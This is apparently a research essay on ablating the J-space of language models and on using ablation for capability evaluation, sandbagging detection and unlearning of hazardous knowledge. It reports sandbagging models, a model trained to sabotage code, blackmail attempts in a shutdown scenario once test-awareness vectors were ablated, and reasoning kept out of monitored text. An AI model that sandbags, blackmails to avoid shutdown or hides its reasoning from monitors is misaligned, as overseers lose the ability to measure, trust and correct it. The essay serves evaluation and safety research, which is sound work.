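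Even a whole word may be too narrow to capture some ideas. The researchers trained another tool to describe Haiku 4.5's activations in short phrases. On a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. No single J-lens vector corresponds to that idea.

In their commentary, Butlin and colleagues distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical W-space, the model's true workspace. The W-space might have a single direction for "sheepdog", or separate directions for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The J-space could miss some of these directions and include others that are not in the W-space. A task that survives ablating the J-space might therefore still depend on the W-space, and a task that fails might have depended on something outside it.

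An ablation that misses multi-token concepts could leave the model able to answer some MMLU questions, since medical and legal terms often take several tokens. But this doesn't readily explain why the model still does well on MMLU and fails on TriviaQA, because many TriviaQA answers are long names that also take several tokens.

The 126 prompts could show how large the problem is. If the ablation mostly misses longer concepts, the ablated model should do much better on prompts with three- or four-token intermediates than on those with one-token intermediates. Deleting the whole-word directions as well should then remove the difference. If accuracy is near zero at every length, the ablation affects more than the J-lens readouts suggest.

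### A part that everything needs

A dramatic failure can also lead readers to conclude too much. Yu and colleagues discovered that some language models contain a few "super weights", individual parameters among billions. They found that setting just one to zero can leave a model unable to write meaningful text and reduce its accuracy on multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing.

A super weight is a tiny part of a model, but almost everything the model does depends on it. If a researcher removed one and tested only mathematics, the model would seem to have lost a specifically mathematical ability. Testing only translation or only grammar would mislead in the same way. The J-space result is interesting because of which tasks survive the ablation, so those tasks need as much scrutiny as the ones that fail.

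*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested whether a model can be taught something new by training only its super weights. It trained the 100 to 8,192 largest ones and froze all other parameters, but this failed. A weight can therefore be essential to a model's abilities without being a useful one to train.

Removing super weights damages a model because they produce extremely large activations that later layers rely on. Ablating directions could accidentally cause similar damage. If a J-lens vector overlaps even slightly with one of these activations, deleting the vector could change the activation substantially. Researchers can check for this by comparing the largest values in the residual stream before and after the ablation, and by testing whether the damage disappears when they restore only those values.

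### Lessons from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the 6502, a 1970s processor, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still load.

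Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* gives the results from an early version of the study. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three from loading. Removing one of the remaining transistors sometimes damaged just one game.

A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong probably belongs to a general circuit that this game happens to use differently. The selective damage was real, but nobody designed the chip to play Donkey Kong, and calling the part a "Donkey Kong transistor" misdescribes what it does. "Summarization" and "sonnet writing" may be equally poor descriptions of what the J-space does.

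The comparison with disabling transistors is a weaker objection to experiments that also change the content of a representation. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", they could predict that the answer would change from 8 to 6, whereas disabling a transistor allows no such prediction. Testing simpler behaviors would also help. If short additions replaced the games, the pattern of failures might reveal which transistors form an adder.

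*Double Dissociation without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) shows that even two opposite patterns of damage can wrongly suggest that a network has separate components. Plaut studied a small artificial neural network that reads words by way of their meanings. Some of its connections map spelling to meaning, and others clean up a rough meaning into an exact one. Damage to the first group harmed the reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to the second harmed the reading of concrete words more. Yet the network had no separate component for either kind of word. Concrete words had richer meanings, so they gained more from the clean-up.

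The double dissociation correctly indicated that the two groups of connections do different jobs, but it would be a mistake to call them the "abstract" and "concrete" modules. Likewise, if two ablations in a language model had opposite effects, researchers would still have to work out what each ablated part computes.

Plaut also compared many lesions of equal size in the same part of the network. Their effects varied, so a single lesion could mislead. Using only a few control ablations could mislead too. Anthropic compared its broadcast heads with five random sets of heads. If the broadcast heads were no different from a random set, they would still have a one-in-six chance of doing the most damage. The broadcast and random ablations differed enough in their effect on reports of injected concepts that chance is an unlikely explanation, but smaller effects would need many more random sets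 to distinguish them from chance.

### A more convincing experiment

A better test of the J-space would use the same facts in four kinds of question. "How many legs does a spider have?" takes one step, while asking about the animal that spins webs takes two. Each would appear with and without the options 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the intact model would have to answer all four versions correctly. The wrong options need to be plausible, or the model might choose "8" just because it associates the number with webs. The two main explanations predict different results under the ablation:

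| What the model needs the J-space for | One step, options | One step, no options | Two steps, options | Two steps, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on an inferred concept | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Producing an answer that the prompt does not supply | Survives | Fails | Survives | Fails |

Both could be true, and then only the first column would survive. Researchers would also need to run the size-matched controls on all four versions, at every strength and layer range used for the J-space ablation. If those controls caused the same losses, general damage would be the better explanation.

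Fifty questions per version would be too few to measure a partial loss. With accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 400 questions. The question set should include intermediates of different lengths, and the researchers should apply the J-lens after the ablated layers to check that the deleted concepts haven't returned.

Before running any experiments, researchers should write down which questions they expect the model to fail. If an answer survives the ablation, they should swap the intermediate for another concept, since a swap can change an answer that an ablation leaves intact.

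## Could ablation profiles serve as dangerous-capability evaluations?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that a developer might release a model with too few safeguards if the model conceals its abilities during these tests. Evaluators therefore try to find out the most a model can do. They use better prompts or extra training to draw out abilities that it doesn't show at first, a process called elicitation.

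An ablated score can't replace a dangerous-capability evaluation, because ablation usually lowers scores and users get the intact model. If an ablation cuts a model's success on a set of hacking problems from 80% to 5%, the released model still solves 80% of them. An ablation profile could at most add information about how the model achieves its intact score.

None of the fourteen tasks in Anthropic's ablation study is hazardous, so the study doesn't directly show how ablation would affect hazardous abilities. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports hacking ability as results on benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. To build an ablation profile of hazardous abilities, researchers might start with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a published test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But WMDP is multiple-choice,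 like MMLU, so the ablated model would probably do well on it even though the subjects are hazardous. Tasks that require the model to produce its own answer would be more informative.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

One way to catch a model working towards something harmful is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. This fails if the model can do the same reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists "opaque reasoning" among the relevant capabilities.

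The simplest way to measure what a model can do without written reasoning is to let it write only its answer. Greenblatt did this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, using 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Sonnet 4.5, the model in Anthropic's fourteen-task study, solved 35% when it had to answer immediately.

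Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a strong high-school competitor. When the prompt stated the problem five times, Opus 4.5 silently solved about half of the problems it had rated at three to four minutes. This puts its time horizon for silent work (the length of task that a model completes half the time) at roughly three to four minutes.

Even these scores depend on the prompt. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, although the numbers contain no information about the problem. Repeating the problem had about the same effect. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, repetition raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 68%, but adding numbers lowered it to 32%. An evaluator who tried only one of these prompts could badly underestimate what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

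Silent reasoning also seems to develop late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find a person's birth year by way of an intermediate person. All the models scored at least 99% on the one-step version, but most did little better than guessing on the two-step version. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Sonnet 4.5 answers almost all of Anthropic's two-hop prompts correctly, so results from small models are a poor guide to large ones.

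A model can also mix silent and written reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. The model still did much better with written reasoning than without it in competition mathematics, science and coding. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model taking two steps silently for each one it writes can reason twice as deeply in the same number of written steps. Someone monitoring the text would then see only part of the reasoning, even if everything written was accurate.

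An ablation could show whether the silent part depends on the J-space. In this invented example, a model attempts the same hazardous problems under four conditions:

| | Can write out its reasoning | Has to answer immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 60% |
| J-space ablated | 70% | 10% |

The first row shows that the model can solve most of the problems without writing out any reasoning. The second suggests that its silent work depends heavily on the J-space, so someone using the J-lens might see some of it. If the ablated model instead scored 55% when it had to answer immediately, much of the silent work would probably not need the deleted vectors, and J-lens monitoring would be less promising.

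Only the second row requires an ablation. The first is much easier to obtain because it doesn't require access to the model's internal activity, and Greenblatt tested models from five developers this way. The first row also measures the intact model, which is the one people use.

Both tests work best when the answer is short. If the task is to write a long program that exploits a security flaw, the model can build up intermediate results in the program itself, so forbidding separate reasoning doesn't force it to do all the work internally.

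### A practised skill or an improvised one

A model might learn some hazardous skills as routines during training and improvise others from general knowledge when prompted. Knowing which kind a skill is could help a developer decide where to look for its source, because the training data should contain many examples of a learned routine but might contain none of an improvised skill.

Suppose that researchers pair a hazardous task with a harmless one of the same format and difficulty, and that guessing earns nothing on either. The scores are invented:

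| | Intact | Ablated | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous task | 80% | 76% | 95% |
| Matched harmless task | 80% | 30% | 38% |

With 100 problems per task, the 46-point gap between the ablated scores has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If size-matched controls affect the two tasks equally, the researchers can conclude that the hazardous task depends less on the deleted vectors than the other task does.

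If a model can still do a hazardous task after ablation, evaluators can't yet conclude that it practised the task. Chemistry and biology have many long names that take several tokens to write, so the capability might survive only because the ablation missed those names.

The model might also have memorized the answers to a published test without learning to solve new problems. Greenblatt found signs of this in older mathematics competitions, where Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of the problems immediately and did no worse on the harder ones. Researchers could check for the same pattern on the hazardous task and write new problems of the same kind. If the intact model still scored 80% on the new problems, memorized answers would not explain the profile.

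The profile also doesn't show which skill is more dangerous, because the intact model succeeds equally often at both. If the ablated scores were swapped, the hazardous skill would look improvised, but it would be just as available to anyone using the model.

If a model kept a high share of its performance on a hazardous task after ablation, that result would be most useful as a warning about monitoring. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that "a sufficiently practiced misaligned behavior" might bypass the J-space, as automatic tasks do. The J-lens might then show nothing suspicious while the model misbehaved.

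The J-lens can sometimes detect trained misbehavior, however. Anthropic examined a model it had trained to sabotage code. When this model began to answer ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even where the output looked unremarkable. An unmodified model showed nothing similar. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the sabotage depended on those words. Researchers could test that by ablating the words' vectors and counting how often the model still inserted a flaw.

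### Good behavior that depends on noticing the test

Anthropic's researchers used a more selective ablation to find out whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognized a test. They gave it a scenario in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, its J-space contained "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

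The researchers listed the words that clearly marked the situation as artificial, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and that appeared among the 20 highest-ranked J-lens words somewhere in the six versions of the scenario. They then deleted those words' vectors at every token position in the workspace layers and ran each version 30 times:

| | Intact | Test-related vectors ablated |
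|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model said that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The first change is partly a product of the method, since deleting the vectors for "fake" and "scenario" makes it harder for the model to call something a fake scenario. The second change is better evidence, because none of the deleted words refers to blackmail. If the ablation had no effect on blackmail, the chance of all thirteen attempts occurring in the ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000.

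The ablation might still have made blackmail more likely by disturbing the model in some other way. A control that deletes equally active vectors for unrelated words would test this.

In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation, so its good behavior didn't depend only on noticing the test. The 7% rate also doesn't estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real company, because a deployed model can usually still represent the idea that something is fake, an ability the ablated model had partly lost.

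This experiment measures propensity, or what a model tends to do, rather than capability. The intact model could presumably already write a threatening email. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find a security flaw needs a different kind of result.

Evaluators can also study propensity without changing a model's internals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute placed the model partway through a transcript whose earlier reasoning and actions pointed towards sabotage. When the model instead began a research task normally, it behaved significantly differently and didn't go "rogue". Such tests show how a model continues a harmful course of action, but not how likely it is to start one.

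### When disturbing a model raises its score

A model that recognizes a capability test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Ablating part of the model or otherwise disturbing it, for example by adding random noise, might then raise the score by interfering with whatever makes the model underperform. A higher score is direct evidence about capability, because these changes don't teach the model the answers.

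In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to models' weights, increasing it in small steps and repeating the process with five random seeds. They then divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. This ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for models performing at full ability and 1.18 to 10.3 for models that underperformed. On WMDP, the ratio was 2.6 for one model told to answer badly but only 1.2 for another.

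In one case, Mistral Large solved only two thirds of 30 school mathematics problems without being told to underperform. It had found a note in which a developer warned that the company would not release the model if it did too well at arithmetic. Two of the noisy copies solved all 30 problems, and the note did not appear in either copy's reasoning.

The ratio can exaggerate hidden ability on multiple-choice tests. A model that deliberately avoids the right answer might score 10% on questions with four options. If noise makes it answer at random, its accuracy rises to 25% and the ratio is 2.5, though the noisy model shows no knowledge. Evaluators should check whether the new score is well above chance. A score far below chance also suggests hidden ability, since a model usually has to know the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

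Noise worked much less well in a harder test. Taylor and colleagues used models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Noise multiplied accuracy by an average of 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. An accuracy of 50% would rise to about 55% in the first case and 52% in the second, a difference too small to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

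Ablating chosen attention heads is more targeted than adding noise. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same questions with instructions to answer either correctly or incorrectly. They measured which heads' outputs varied together across questions and grouped the heads accordingly. Then they ablated the heads that lost the most connections within their group when the model was underperforming.

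This raised MMLU scores in all four models by more than the average for random heads, including random heads from the same layers. When the models were trying to answer correctly, the ablation cost them at most 1.25 percentage points. Niyigaba and colleagues also combined the ablation with other methods. These are the WMDP results for Llama-3.3-70B when instructed to underperform:

| What the researchers did | Accuracy on WMDP |
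|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5% |
| Added five worked examples to the prompt | 22.4% |
| Added the examples and ablated the heads | 39.0% |
| Trained small adjustments to the selected heads | 62.9% |

The ablation raised accuracy to 39.0%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it revealed knowledge that the first two scores did not. But the result after training shows that much of the model's knowledge was still hidden. A dangerous-capability evaluation that stopped after the ablation would have underestimated the model.

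The method also helped much less with models whose underperformance came from training rather than an instruction. Adding the ablation to worked examples or a prewritten start to the answer raised their scores by at most 1.4 points.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found that changing a single direction can be enough. They took the average residual stream when a model was answering honestly, subtracted the average when it was underperforming, and scaled the difference to length one to get a direction v. They then edited the residual stream h in one layer:

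h′ = h + (t − h·v)v

Here t is the average of h·v when the model answers honestly, so the edit is a mean ablation that uses the honest average.

The edit has to come after the layers that write the signal to underperform into this direction, but before the model uses that signal to choose an answer. If the edit comes too early, later layers can write the signal back. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the edit restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs. Across all runs, it typically closed 96% of the gap between the underperforming and honest scores.

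The edit failed at every layer in models that had gone through circuit breaking, training that here pushed the model's representations away from their usual values across many layers. The edit also requires examples of the model answering honestly. Tan and colleagues used 40 such questions to find v, but an auditor who suspects a model of sandbagging may not know how to make it answer honestly.

Ordinary training on correct answers is the best-supported way to recover hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single worked solution to a test problem restored the full performance of their underperforming models on that test. It also sometimes improved honest models, by ten points in one case, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for a capability evaluation, where the aim is to find the highest score the model can reach, whatever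 held it back.

Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag spontaneously. Training also requires correct solutions, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Noise and ablation could be useful for such work if someone can still judge the results.

Evaluators could also delete the test-related J-lens vectors while a model takes a capability test. A large rise in the score would suggest that the model had been holding back because it recognized the test. An unchanged score would not rule out that the model was holding back, because a well-practised habit of underperforming might not depend on those vectors.

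### What validation would require

Researchers would first have to test ablation profiles on models whose training they already know. To check whether a profile can show that a model has practised a skill, they could choose a harmless substitute for a hazardous skill and train some copies of a model on the whole skill and others on its parts separately, until both groups performed equally well. Evaluators who didn't know how each copy was trained would then have to sort the copies by their profiles.

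Taylor and colleagues ran a test of this kind for sandbagging, and their results show how difficult it can be to detect. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed, and gave the honest ones harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives. The other team classified only one of the five correctly using transcripts, prompts and activation measurements, and two when it could also train the models.

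A profile would need to meet several other conditions before it could inform a decision about release:

- Evaluators would have to elicit the intact model's best performance first. If the model was sandbagging, the ablation might raise its score, and the retained share would not measure how much of its ability survived.
- The difference between hazardous and harmless tasks would have to appear in many matched pairs, on newly written problems and at several ablation strengths, but not under size-matched controls.
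- The profile would have to predict something useful, such as whether J-lens monitoring catches the behavior, better than a cheaper test that forbids written reasoning.
- The method would have to work on models that someone has trained to defeat it, as circuit breaking defeated Tan and colleagues' edit.
- Outside evaluators would need enough access to a model's internal activity to run the ablation themselves, or they would have to rely on the developer's choice of layers, vectors and controls.

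## Can ablation remove one capability and leave the rest?

Developers sometimes want a model to lose one capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and keep everything else. They may switch the capability off while the model runs, edit it out of the weights, or remove it so thoroughly that further training restores it only slowly.

The J-space ablation changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. This could be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the ablation. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) tests another such method, which holds chosen sparse-autoencoder features at fixed values under certain conditions.

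Researchers use a relearning test to find out whether a capability is gone or just suppressed. They train the altered model on the removed subject and measure how much training it takes to restore the capability. Any model can learn a subject from enough text, so the fair comparison is with a model that never learned it. If the altered model learns much faster than that model, some of the capability must have remained in its weights.

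### Deleting the whole J-space

The J-space ablation would be a poor way to remove a hazardous capability. It badly damages summarization and translation, which people need for harmless work. It would also probably leave most of the knowledge that WMDP measures, because MMLU performance survives the ablation and the two tests have the same format. No published experiment seems to have tested the J-space ablation on WMDP directly.

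The inference could fail in two ways. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its average could stay stable despite a large loss in virology or computer security, the two subjects closest to WMDP. Some WMDP questions also require reasoning about computer code, which may take more silent steps than a typical MMLU question.

A high WMDP score after the ablation wouldn't prove that the knowledge had survived, either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They made two stricter versions of the test. One drops the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other compares the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together.

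Running the ablation on both versions in an open model such as Qwen would test the inference and show whether hiding the options makes the damage worse.

### Deleting a few chosen vectors

Anthropic's researchers got a much more selective effect by deleting only certain J-lens vectors. They had first trained Claude Haiku 4.5 with what they call counterfactual reflection training. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" to unfinished transcripts of the model at work, and trained the model to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The model learned only from the reflections, and nobody asked it to reflect during the tests.

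*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports two tests of honesty. In the first, the model has to write a progress report after an agent has failed to find a software bug and has secretly created one. In the second, the model plays a professional whose instructions contain a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another language model graded each response from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

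After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared much more often in the model's J-space while it read the test prompts. The researchers listed the ethics-related words that had increased most on each test, and deleted their vectors throughout the workspace layers:

| | Haiku 4.5 before reflection training | Haiku 4.5 after reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug, intact | 0.25 | 0.07 |
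| Fabricated bug, 176 vectors ablated | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim, intact | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden aim, 63 vectors ablated | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the ablation removed most of the improvement from training but didn't change the original model's score. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on those vectors, because an ablation that made any model less honest would have raised the original model's score too.

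The second result is less clear. The ablation made both models more dishonest, and the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. More than half of the trained model's increase (0.10 of 0.18) also appeared in the original model, so that part may have little to do with what the training added. The researchers suggest that the rest of the improvement depends on J-space content outside their list, or on changes that the J-lens misses.

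These ablations changed a propensity, since the original model could presumably write an honest report but did so less often. Deleting 176 equally active vectors for unrelated words would show whether the new habit was simply fragile. It is also unclear what else the model lost, but running the fourteen tasks would show whether its other abilities survived.

Safeguards can also rest on a small set of representations, and a model can lose them in the same way.

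### Editing the representations of a subject

Hazardous knowledge covers thousands of facts, so deleting a short list of words is unlikely to remove it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, instead trained models to represent hazardous text differently. Their method, which they called CUT, minimizes

L = ‖h_new(x_f) − (h_old(x_f) + c·u)‖² + α‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is a hazardous text and x_r an ordinary one, and h_old and h_new are the activations at one layer before and after the edit. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text along a direction u. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and c and α set their strengths. Li and colleagues found u by telling the model it was a novice at a topic, then an expert, and subtracting the second activation from the first. They changed the weights of only three layers.

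In Zephyr-7B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. After correction for guessing, the model kept 11% of its score on the hazardous questions and 96% on MMLU. However, accuracy dropped sharply on MMLU's questions in the neighboring subjects of virology and computer security, though not in college biology.

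The knowledge seemed to be gone in two tests, neither of which involved retraining the model. Classifiers trained on the edited model's activations barely beat chance at picking the right answers, and an automated search for prompts to elicit the knowledge failed on the two questions tried.

The method later became representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) explains that RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text in a random direction. Models edited this way relearned quickly.

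A method that Das and Roy (2026) describe in *Where, What, and How to Forget* is closer to the ablations in earlier sections. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and moved activations between the two, to find the parts of the model that most affected the answer. In those parts, they found the few directions along which the pairs differed most, and took out whatever overlapped with the directions that ordinary tasks use. They then changed each weight matrix W as follows:

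W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

The columns of Q are the remaining directions, and λ sets the strength of the edit. When λ is 1, W′ gives the same output as W would with those directions ablated from its input. The edit therefore makes a run-time ablation permanent. Das and Roy then trained a small share of the weights to weaken any other routes to the same knowledge.

In Qwen3-8B, the targeted edit lowered average accuracy on the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general benchmarks. Training the whole model to do badly on hazardous text lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8%, but the model kept only 87.4% of its general performance.

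After the ablation, the model still had 37% of its above-chance accuracy on the targeted capability, although some of that could come from cues such as the length of the answers. Relearning the capability took longer than after the less targeted methods, but enough training partly restored it.

### Knowledge that no longer shows

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to look for leftover knowledge in 398 public models. The models had learned facts about fictitious authors, and other researchers had then suppressed those facts using eight methods. Song and colleagues asked questions that pointed to an author without naming them. When the model didn't give the name, they counted how often part of it was still among the ten highest-ranked J-lens words in any of the middle-to-late layers.

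The median score was 0.69 on a scale where 0 matched a model that had never learned about the authors and 1 matched the original model. 85% of the models had the name in their J-space more often than the model that had never learned it. Scores varied widely by method, with a median of 0.00 for NPO and 1.00 for a method that trained models to say they didn't know.

The score also helped predict relearning. Song and colleagues trained the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others, so the training didn't teach the tested facts directly. Models with higher scores recovered faster and more fully, but the score couldn't predict which facts would come back.

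When Song and colleagues trained models to lower the score itself, the names became less visible to the J-lens, but the models recovered more of the facts after relearning. The training had hidden the knowledge without deleting it. Training a model to keep a name out of its J-space isn't the same as ablating the name, but the result is a reason for caution about J-space ablation, because a concept can disappear from the J-space while the weights that produce it remain.

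Lee and colleagues show even more clearly that suppressing a capability differs from removing it. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two gave almost identical predictions. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

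A capability profile measures only outputs, so the two models would have had nearly the same profile before the relearning test, even though one still held most of what it needed to read Korean.

### Copying the model without the capability

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by training a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs. The third model then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. It had learned English from those outputs without gaining a hidden ability in Korean, and it had no old weights in which that ability could survive.

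In practice, a developer has no model to copy that completely lacks the unwanted capability. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the capability with an ordinary method such as RMU, then trained a new model on the suppressed model's outputs, which is called distillation. The new models relearned the capability much more slowly than the suppressed ones. The results were weaker when the suppression had already damaged other abilities. For example, after RMU the arithmetic model solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, an ability it was supposed to keep.

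Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

θ is the model's weights, N is random noise and β is the scale of the noise. When α is 0, nothing changes. As α rises, less of the old model remains, the repair takes longer, and the capability becomes harder to relearn. At the strongest settings, the language and arithmetic models resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation that retraining required. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

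The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues shrank the weights of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, without adding noise, and repaired it by distillation. The model became slower to relearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, but its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

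Distillation requires a suppressed model whose outputs reveal little of the capability and much of everything else, but nobody has to find where the capability is located inside the model.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can go

A developer who trains a model from scratch can also choose where it stores knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this in a model with 28 million parameters by confining what it learned from chosen texts to a set of extra neurons, then deleting those neurons. After a correction for general damage, the resulting model resisted retraining about as well as one treated with RMU. Filtering the texts out of the training data worked better.

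Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. The training then treated three groups of articles differently:

- On biology articles, the whole model made the prediction, but only the reserved parts learned from it.
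- On a tenth of the other articles, the reserved parts were silent, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, every part worked and learned normally.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. This is a zero ablation, but it carries much less risk of spoofing than usual because the model has already trained with those same weights at zero.

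The method works well even when some text is mislabeled. Once the reserved parts have begun to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject also changes mainly those parts. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the capability to remove, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

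Removing the capability also made the model slightly worse on general topics, as if about 5% of the computation had been wasted. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the model did better than one trained without any articles on those subjects, but worse than one trained on everything except biology articles.

For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unaltered model:

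| How the model lost biology | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after normal training | 50 | 13 million |
| Training without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Training without biology or related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, deleting the reserved weights removed biology about as thoroughly as never teaching it. Some of the delay might occur because the model is weaker overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues retrained less fully trained versions of the filtered models, and found that the advantage over training without biology articles disappeared in the later stages.

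The largest of these models had 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful score on WMDP. The experiment therefore shows that the model became worse at predicting biology articles, which isn't quite the same as being unable to help with a hazardous task.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering in larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list based on papers about hazardous biology. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the documents flagged in the final training stage and put the harmless ones back into the training data.

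The filtered models performed at chance on the version of WMDP's biology test that hides the other options, and they showed no clear loss on general benchmarks. They still did somewhat better than chance on the multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text, led to lower scores than filtering on the multiple-choice version but higher scores on the version with hidden options.

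A likely explanation is that a filtered model can still process the question and use cues in the options, while circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the question altogether. A multiple-choice score close to 25% may therefore reflect disruption more than a lack of knowledge. The same could be true of the 29.3% that Li and colleagues measured after their edit.

The filtered models also resisted relearning better than any other model in the study, through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, as expected if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that the weights still hold.

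A different weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put one in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, until the researchers combined the passage with further training on the subject. The J-space ablation probably wouldn't stop a model from using such a passage either, because Sonnet 4.5 could still find answers in a passage after the ablation.

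Filtering may also work only for certain kinds of capability. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model can learn from only a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. By the same logic, filtering would do little to prevent a hazardous skill that a model improvises from general knowledge and reasoning, because there may be no particular documents to leave out.

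### Are bottlenecked capabilities easier to remove?

A capability that depends on a few representations should be easier to switch off than one spread across the whole model. But switching it off may also damage other capabilities if they depend on the same representations, as they do with the J-space. The 176 ethics-related vectors made a better target because the original model hardly depended on them in the first honesty test.

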